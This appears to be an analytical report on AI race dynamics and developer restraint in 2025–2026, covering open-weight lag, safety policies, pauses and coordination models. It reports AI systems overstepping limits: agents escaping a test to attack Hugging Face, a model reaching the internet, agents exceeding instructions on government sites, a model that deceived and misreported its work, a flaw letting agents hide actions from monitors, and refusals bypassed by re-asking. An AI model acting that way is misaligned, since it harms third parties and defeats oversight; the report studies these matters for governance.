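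The leading developer could also supply evidence of danger, since it sees new risks months before anyone else. A convincing demonstration could persuade governments and rivals to be careful. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, which prompted international warnings to strengthen cyber defences. But Karnofsky pointed out that impressive results can also spur incautious developers to race harder, so he favoured sharing some of this evidence selectively and safety techniques widely.

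Safe systems could also help less directly, by doing alignment research or helping governments look for dangerous projects. If many people used them, a misaligned AI would find it harder to make money or gain allies, because it would have to compete with safe systems of similar power.

Defensive work could reduce total risk by more than the careful developers' own adoption does. Suppose the three careful developers in the example adopt the method, and their defensive work prevents a quarter of the catastrophes that the other two would have caused. Total risk falls from 16.0 to 12.3 per cent, about twice the reduction from adoption itself.

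However, the company doing this work might have to take more risks to keep its lead. In the same example, it could raise its own risk from 0.25 per cent to about 4.4 per cent before it cancelled the benefit of the defence. A company could easily misjudge this trade-off. Karnofsky warned that developers would be biased towards thinking their systems safer than everyone else's, and so concluding that they should go ahead.

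Karnofsky considered an optimistic case in which safe AI takes only about 10 per cent more effort than dangerous AI. He still found it nerve-racking, because so many developers could try to skip the extra work. Most of the measures he recommended go beyond what markets reward, and some, such as worldwide monitoring, need governments. One reader doubted that today's institutions were competent enough to do this. Karnofsky agreed that better institutions would help but worried that AI might arrive before anyone could build them.

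In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, rejected the common view that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would like to slow down but feels forced to race. A chapter of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* is titled "The AGI race isn't a coordination failure". If he is right, many developers would keep going even if their rivals stopped, so a careful company that dropped out would achieve little by its example. This strengthens the case for staying in front, but Karnofsky has an interest in that conclusion because his employer is trying to do so.

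### What open-weight models change

The formula counts each developer once, but after an open-weight release, everyone who can modify the model is another possible source of risk. If 10,000 groups could each remove the model's safeguards and each had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe with it, together they would add a risk of about 1 per cent, as much as one of the careful developers in the example. The model's creator could do nothing to reduce that risk after the release.

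The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this problem for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The paper points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo this training easily. AISI's testers did not need to undo it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they could get past its refusals by asking a few more times.

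AISI also measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how well either kind of model would do against a well-protected company.

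Newer results suggest that the gap has stopped closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures can't be compared to tell whether the gap has grown. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, and it helped with attacks without objecting.

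Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months in general capability comes from Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, who studied January to May 2026. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag grew to six months when they required the open model to score strictly higher. They think their method may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* also suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate, although private testers may sometimes use degraded copies of the open models.

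Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, so a filter on a closed model keeps a given capability from attackers for about that long. If the lag is six months, the filter works for a quarter of the first two years. After that, it can no longer keep that capability from attackers, but it can still be valuable because the closed model's successors will have newer and more dangerous capabilities.

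AISI describes the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally good model without safeguards. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

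Recent work by Epoch AI supports Papadatos's point about speed. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. A fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A careful leader that finds thousands of flaws could therefore help attackers as well as defenders unless software makers deliver repairs much faster than they do now.

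## What have developers done when safety and speed conflicted?

The race models predict that a developer will cut back on safety when a rival is close behind, and will be reluctant to slow down unless its rivals do too. Leading developers faced this choice several times in 2025 and 2026. Some weakened their promises, much as the models predict, but some accepted delays while their competitors kept going.

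### A promise that depends on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". In April 2025, OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

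OpenAI defends the clause by pointing to its four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's).

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Even with the conditions, the clause ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the behaviour of its least careful competitor. That is easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. If attackers can already use an equally powerful model with no filter, a looser filter at OpenAI may add little danger. But a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own systems less likely to escape control.

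The clause did not slow OpenAI down, and it gave the company an option to use later. If OpenAI keeps its promise to announce any adjustment, outsiders will at least know when it uses that option.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic gave up a stronger promise. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its progress in building them outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes the commitment similarly.

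Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its reason comes from the theory of races. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In Polborn's model, too, one player's extra care makes nobody safer, but that result depends on all players sharing one threshold for disaster. If each developer adds a separate risk, a pause by one reduces total risk, at least until the others respond.

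Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It dropped the promise because it expected competition to force it to choose between keeping the promise and keeping pace with other developers.

The new policy still has three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

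- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay if necessary.
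- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match the result, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment resembles the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. It may rarely apply, because the lead has been passing from one developer to another within weeks. A single secretive competitor could make the second fail. The third is the most useful for spreading a published alignment method because it gives Anthropic a reason to adopt a rival's discovery, but only if the method is cheap enough.

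In a post defending the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have kept the old promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

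Competition was still an important part of the explanation. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety commitments were worth much. In exchange, Anthropic offered measures including a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments". Outsiders could learn more from the reports than from the old policy, because Anthropic had left the later safety levels mostly undefined. But a report does not oblige the company to stop.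 Anthropic issued three further versions of the policy by 26 May.

### OpenAI pauses after a breach

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services but does not name them.

OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before restarting it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. It held its largest planned training run longer while it did smaller experiments.

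On 7 August, OpenAI also said it would slow the release of Astra, a new model that was not involved in the breach, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

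OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total, but estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing used by the models it monitors. Anthropic's latest misuse filter adds only about 1 per cent, but the two systems do different jobs. OpenAI's also examines what the company's own agents do during training and testing, which requires larger models to investigate anything suspicious.

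OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not pause its most capable models. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said that the safeguards in a 186-page report made one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after the company mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic did pause some higher-risk training environments in August, and Meta delayed a Muse model, so OpenAI was not the only developer to slow some of its work.

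OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level but that its safeguards were good enough for release. The public slowdown had lasted 25 days.

OpenAI says it used the pause well. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, with the usual safeguards switched off, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. However, OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself. It also credits Astra's behaviour to several long-running projects, so the pause may explain only part of the improvement.

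### A second pause

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It announced the pause five days later, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites that summer. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

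During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

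The public seems to have learned this much later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the company's statement to 23 October. A rival that relied on public announcements could have believed for three weeks that OpenAI's training was still paused. That mistake might have encouraged restraint, but developers that cannot verify each other's pauses also cannot detect cheating.

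Outsiders also had trouble checking the repairs. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. In October, the two groups said they had not verified this.

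A company that pauses training can still sell models it has already trained. OpenAI lists three new model launches during the 11-day pause: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September.

### A flagship that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September, OpenAI also said it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task a user had authorised, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there’s a trade-off".

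Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off. The model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to give up early, but it could also carry on without asking permission, even when it had to use outside tools that might be unsafe. The persistence that helps an agent get around a broken link is dangerous when it also leads the agent to get around limits on what it may do.

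The decision left OpenAI without a new flagship just before its annual developer conference. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI limited the damage by launching GPT-6.1 Sol a day later and advertising it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. It also kept Astra's underlying model to train it further.

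OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months after abandoning the model's predecessor. OpenAI says it beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that it was also the first publicly released OpenAI model to reach the company's "High" level for speeding up AI research. Gray Swan later found that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated on tasks, so the delay may have given customers a better-behaved model, but it did not give them a less powerful one.

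OpenAI had an ordinary commercial reason to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, because customers would soon notice an agent that exceeded its instructions and gave false accounts of its work. The case is good evidence that a developer will delay a flagship model over faults of this kind, but much weaker evidence that a developer would do so over a small chance of catastrophe that no customer could see.

### Anthropic delays its next model

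On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic had set a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation and had not yet met it. Amodei said the decision did not follow a safety incident.

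UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) puts Anthropic's delay at six weeks or more. The company had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as monitoring and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the weights harder to steal. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to recover some of the lost time, but not all.

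Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released new flagship models that month. Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass humans, but their statement, as UA.News describes it, did not match the delay.

This is the strongest case of restraint in the record, because Anthropic gave up time on its next flagship model when it had no new breach to explain. But the decision followed months of incidents across the industry, some of them Anthropic's own, so it is not an example of restraint before any harm. Anthropic could also wait more easily than most developers. It had raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on 19 November, and its newest model had topped a leading ranking that month.

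### Did the pauses slow the race?

Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of how far each delay set a company back. The top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 0.27 a week. The table shows how far a company would fall behind that trend if it made no progress during each delay.

| Delay | Length | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach | 14 days | 0.5 |
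| OpenAI's slowdown of Astra | 25 days | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's training pause, September | 11 days | 0.4 |
| From the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 to 47 days | 0.7 to 1.8 |
| Anthropic's delay in pre-training | At least 6 weeks | At least 1.6 |

In late May, OpenAI led Google by 2.8 points and Anthropic by 3.2, so on those figures no single delay in the table would have moved it out of first place. The real losses were probably smaller than estimated, because other research continued and some of the delays overlapped. They could have been larger if the paused work held up several later models.

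The industry as a whole showed little sign of slowing down. By Amar Ujala's count, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta together launched about 0.8 models a week in 2026 before 7 October and two a week in the six weeks after it. Many of these were cheaper versions of existing models, and developers had probably trained some of them before their leaders called for a slower pace in September.

The delays fit race models in which small differences in speed rarely decide the winner, such as Emery-Xu and colleagues' model when luck matters a lot. A developer in such a race can stop for two weeks without much reducing its chance of winning. None of the cases shows what a developer would do if safety required a year's delay, or if it believed that the next AI model would decide who wins.

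### Why did the companies slow down?

Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed security failures, and the company had reasons to be careful besides the danger itself. Florida's attorney general had sued it in June and later asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue agents for the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Another breach could have done the company serious legal and political harm.

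Incidents can make restraint worthwhile for developers in a way that the standard race models leave out. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team learns nothing about the danger until the race ends in success or disaster. OpenAI got a warning from the Hugging Face breach, which frightened people but was survivable. Developers might not get such a warning before a larger failure, so their response to the breach is a poor guide to how they behave without one.

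OpenAI had acted on a less public warning earlier in the summer. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post dated 20 July, it said it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed, and had then used those failures to design new tests. The pause probably began before the Hugging Face breach became public, so fear of bad publicity explains it less well. But the model was only in limited internal use, so OpenAI gave up fairly little by pausing it.

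Staff may also have influenced the decisions. By August, four people had left OpenAI: Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios does not say why they left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Further resignations and public criticism from staff came in September.

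If Freedman is right, pausing had a competitive benefit, because a laboratory that loses its researchers also slows down. This benefit would shrink over time if the most worried researchers left and their replacements were less worried.

Pressure from investors could have favored either pausing or continuing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when they disagreed about pausing in August. A company in that position wants to look responsible but also to show that its products are improving. An article from The Conversation, which EconoTimes republished as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, asked whether the proposed slowdown was a safety measure or a "strategic retreat". A company that needs time to repair its security, or that cannot get enough chips, has good reason to describe the delay as caution.

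The companies' reasons for speeding up deserve the same suspicion. Anthropic said in February that it could not promise to stop on its own, but in November it did so for at least six weeks. This suggests that competition left Anthropic with more freedom than its policy implied. The earlier argument may still have been sincere, because a company can accept a short delay and still refuse to commit to a long one.

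Political pressure mostly favoured speed. Donald Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there. Cheng (2026) noted in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration even as the major laboratories agreed on the need to slow down.

Anthropic's next decision could be more revealing than its first. Amodei said the company would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its security progress by January. If Anthropic does so while OpenAI and Google release stronger models, it will be accepting a loss that its shareholders can measure. If it starts training on schedule, outsiders will need evidence that it met its new standard, because a company under pressure to catch up might instead lower the standard.

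## What could make rivals adopt the same safeguards or slow down together?

The companies that paused in 2026 did so alone and for weeks at a time, while their competitors kept working. Safety might require a slowdown of a year, or a safeguard that takes a large share of a developer's computing power. Few companies would accept either unless their rivals did the same. Rivals might act together because each finds it profitable, because they have agreed to and can check that the others comply, or because a government forces them to.

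### Slowing down without a government

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two firms that care only about profit would hold AI development to a safe pace of their own accord. The model works as follows:

- At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is all the progress it has made so far.
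- A safety threshold marks how much capability the world can handle. It rises at a fixed speed, *g*, which is slower than racing and which neither firm controls.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) may grow with the distance.
- A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

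If the firms pace, they advance together along the threshold at speed *g*. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever either firm is above the threshold. There are then three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot last and the firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm could do better by changing only its own plan.
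- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs for the hazard are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for disaster, so neither would gain from an agreement to slow down. At 0.7, both would earn more if both paced, but a firm whose rival always races does better by racing too. At 1.2, a firm gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never does.

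Firms can be trapped only in the middle case. In one example, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races can expect 0.345 per unit of its current profit if it races immediately, and 0.340 if it waits at the threshold until the rival catches up and then races. The firm therefore races immediately, even though waiting would lose it only 1.5 per cent.

Whether the firms cooperate also depends on where they start. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader just above the threshold stops and lets the other firm catch up. If the leader is far above the threshold, waiting would take too long, so it races forever. An alignment breakthrough that suddenly raised the threshold could therefore make cooperation possible for firms that had been too far above it.

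### Why faster safety research may not be enough

Faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.3 and α and β as before, racing is the only possible outcome when *g* is 0.5. Racing and pacing are both possible when *g* is 0.8, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when *g* is 0.9.

That result depends on the hazard jumping to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because a racing firm pulls away from the threshold more slowly. The firms then have less reason to avoid racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this second effect is never stronger than the first, but that racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close *g* gets to 1.

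The next table shows how steeply the hazard must rise with distance for each outcome. It uses their formulas with α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3, which measures how much the firms prefer early profits to later ones.

| Speed of safety progress, compared with racing | Pacing cannot last if the steepness is below | Permanent racing cannot last if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 7.4 |
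| 90% | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Just under 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If the steepness is 6, speeding up safety research from 50 to 90 per cent of racing speed removes the racing equilibrium. If the steepness is 3, no improvement in safety research can remove that equilibrium, and if it is 1.5, no improvement can make pacing last. Safety researchers can make cooperation easier, but at a steepness of 3 or 1.5, something else has to bring cooperation about or replace it.

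### Why secret progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, as it does when developers use new models internally before releasing them. During that delay, a firm can break an understanding to advance no faster than safety does, and race unnoticed. If safety advances at half the racing speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead.

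Cooperation can survive a longer delay when the danger is greater. With a constant hazard and the same values as before, pacing can survive a delay of up to 0.09 of the model's time units at a hazard of 0.6, 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.61 at 0.9. Pacing fails at a hazard below 0.5 however short the delay, and can survive any delay at a hazard above 1. Openness about internal models therefore matters most between those two levels, where the firms want to cooperate but could gain by cheating. Even there, openness only makes pacing possible, because racing is still an equilibrium whenever there is any delay.

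Pacing would be harder for real developers than for the two firms in the model. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas actual companies disagree about how dangerous their systems are, and there are more than two of them. On the other hand, the firms in the model ignore harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms took that harm into account.

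### How much of the pressure comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, tries to separate the reasons for racing. In its model, three companies divide their computing power among research on stronger AI, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The companies can all lose everything in a catastrophe caused by any one of them, and a company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

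Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a company would accept it. If one rule bound all three companies, they would accept a month that lowered the total hazard by 0.25 points. (When risks are small, a point of hazard is about one percentage point of probability.) A racing company requires about 8.3 points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points because profits are worth more if they come sooner.
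- 0.50 points because the company counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds.
- 7.5 points because a delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

The prize looks overwhelmingly important here, but Gan did not measure its size. Gan assumes that racing companies put half their computing into capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff period come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

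The share of the risk attributed to the contest for the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, and a common rule then lowers it to 6, so the contest seems to account for 91 per cent of the total reduction. But if each company first counts all the danger from its own research, the chance falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. It falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

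The table compares several ways of restraining the three companies.

| What the companies do | Computing used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the best common rule | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety instead of 5%, but choose their own speed | 75% | 54% |
| All follow the best common rule that delays arrival by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
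| All follow the best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

One company's restraint achieves 27 per cent of what the unlimited common rule would. That rule nearly bans capability research and lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 69. A government might find the one-year delay easier to impose, but that delay leaves the chance of catastrophe near one half.

The third row is another case of risk compensation, since the companies race faster once they do more safety work. When Gan instead makes safety research more productive, the companies' response cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the gain, close to the share lost in the calculation with Jensen and colleagues' formulas.

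The companies also slow to the pace a common rule would set if they all publish every capability discovery immediately. No company can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps a company win the prize. Gan treats this as an ideal that actual open-weight releases don't reach, because companies publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also help foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out.

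### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and contains nothing about how fast companies may develop AI.

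Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. The Accord could lower risk by getting companies to do more safety work, but in the table's estimates, the chance of catastrophe would still be over half even if all of them used five times as much of their computing for safety.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that companies earn nothing from customers before the race ends. A real company might delay an AI model if a bad audit would drive away customers or investors. But the Accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, which weakens that pressure.

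The government has done little to enforce it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body Trump set up in October has no statutory authority.

### What the developers have proposed

In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the United States government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The first version had 1,171 signatures, which grew to 1,386 by September. Fortune (2026) notes that the signatories came from companies that normally compete fiercely. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

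The reason for government help in *Pacing the Frontier* is the same as in the race models: each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on the statement that he would also like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

Amodei went further in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, then coordinate on the pace of development, and finally seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the essay, while Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination and said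 each company should take responsibility for its own products.

By December 2026, the companies had talked about common standards but had announced no agreement that limited how fast any of them could develop AI.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began carrying out its commitment in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

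UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring in evaluators in a similar way.

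Access during development matters because a test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach arose well before outsiders usually receive a model. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, which can't be discovered by testing the finished model. Apollo Research is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports that conclusion.

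In Fudenberg and Koh's model, embedded evaluators would help by shortening the time in which a company can race unnoticed, but only if they tell competitors, directly or through publication, how fast the company is going. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing and training as commercially sensitive. A report that the company's safeguards were adequate would do little to reassure a rival if it left out the company's speed.

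Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get much larger teams. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order changes. METR can publish a warning, but Anthropic decides what to do about it and could end the arrangement.

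### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

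According to a Chinese summary of that report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, define what companies must do to keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The organisers had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government's testing centre.

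These tasks address several of the reasons a safety method fails to spread. A common definition would make it harder for a company to adopt a method in name only, and certified auditors could check whether the company actually used it. If SAFA told each member that the others had adopted a safeguard, none would have to fear being the only one to pay for it.

SAFA's weakness is its membership. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. The three companies most willing to join also have the best safety grades, and the earlier calculation with five developers showed that total risk can fall only slightly when only the careful ones adopt a method.

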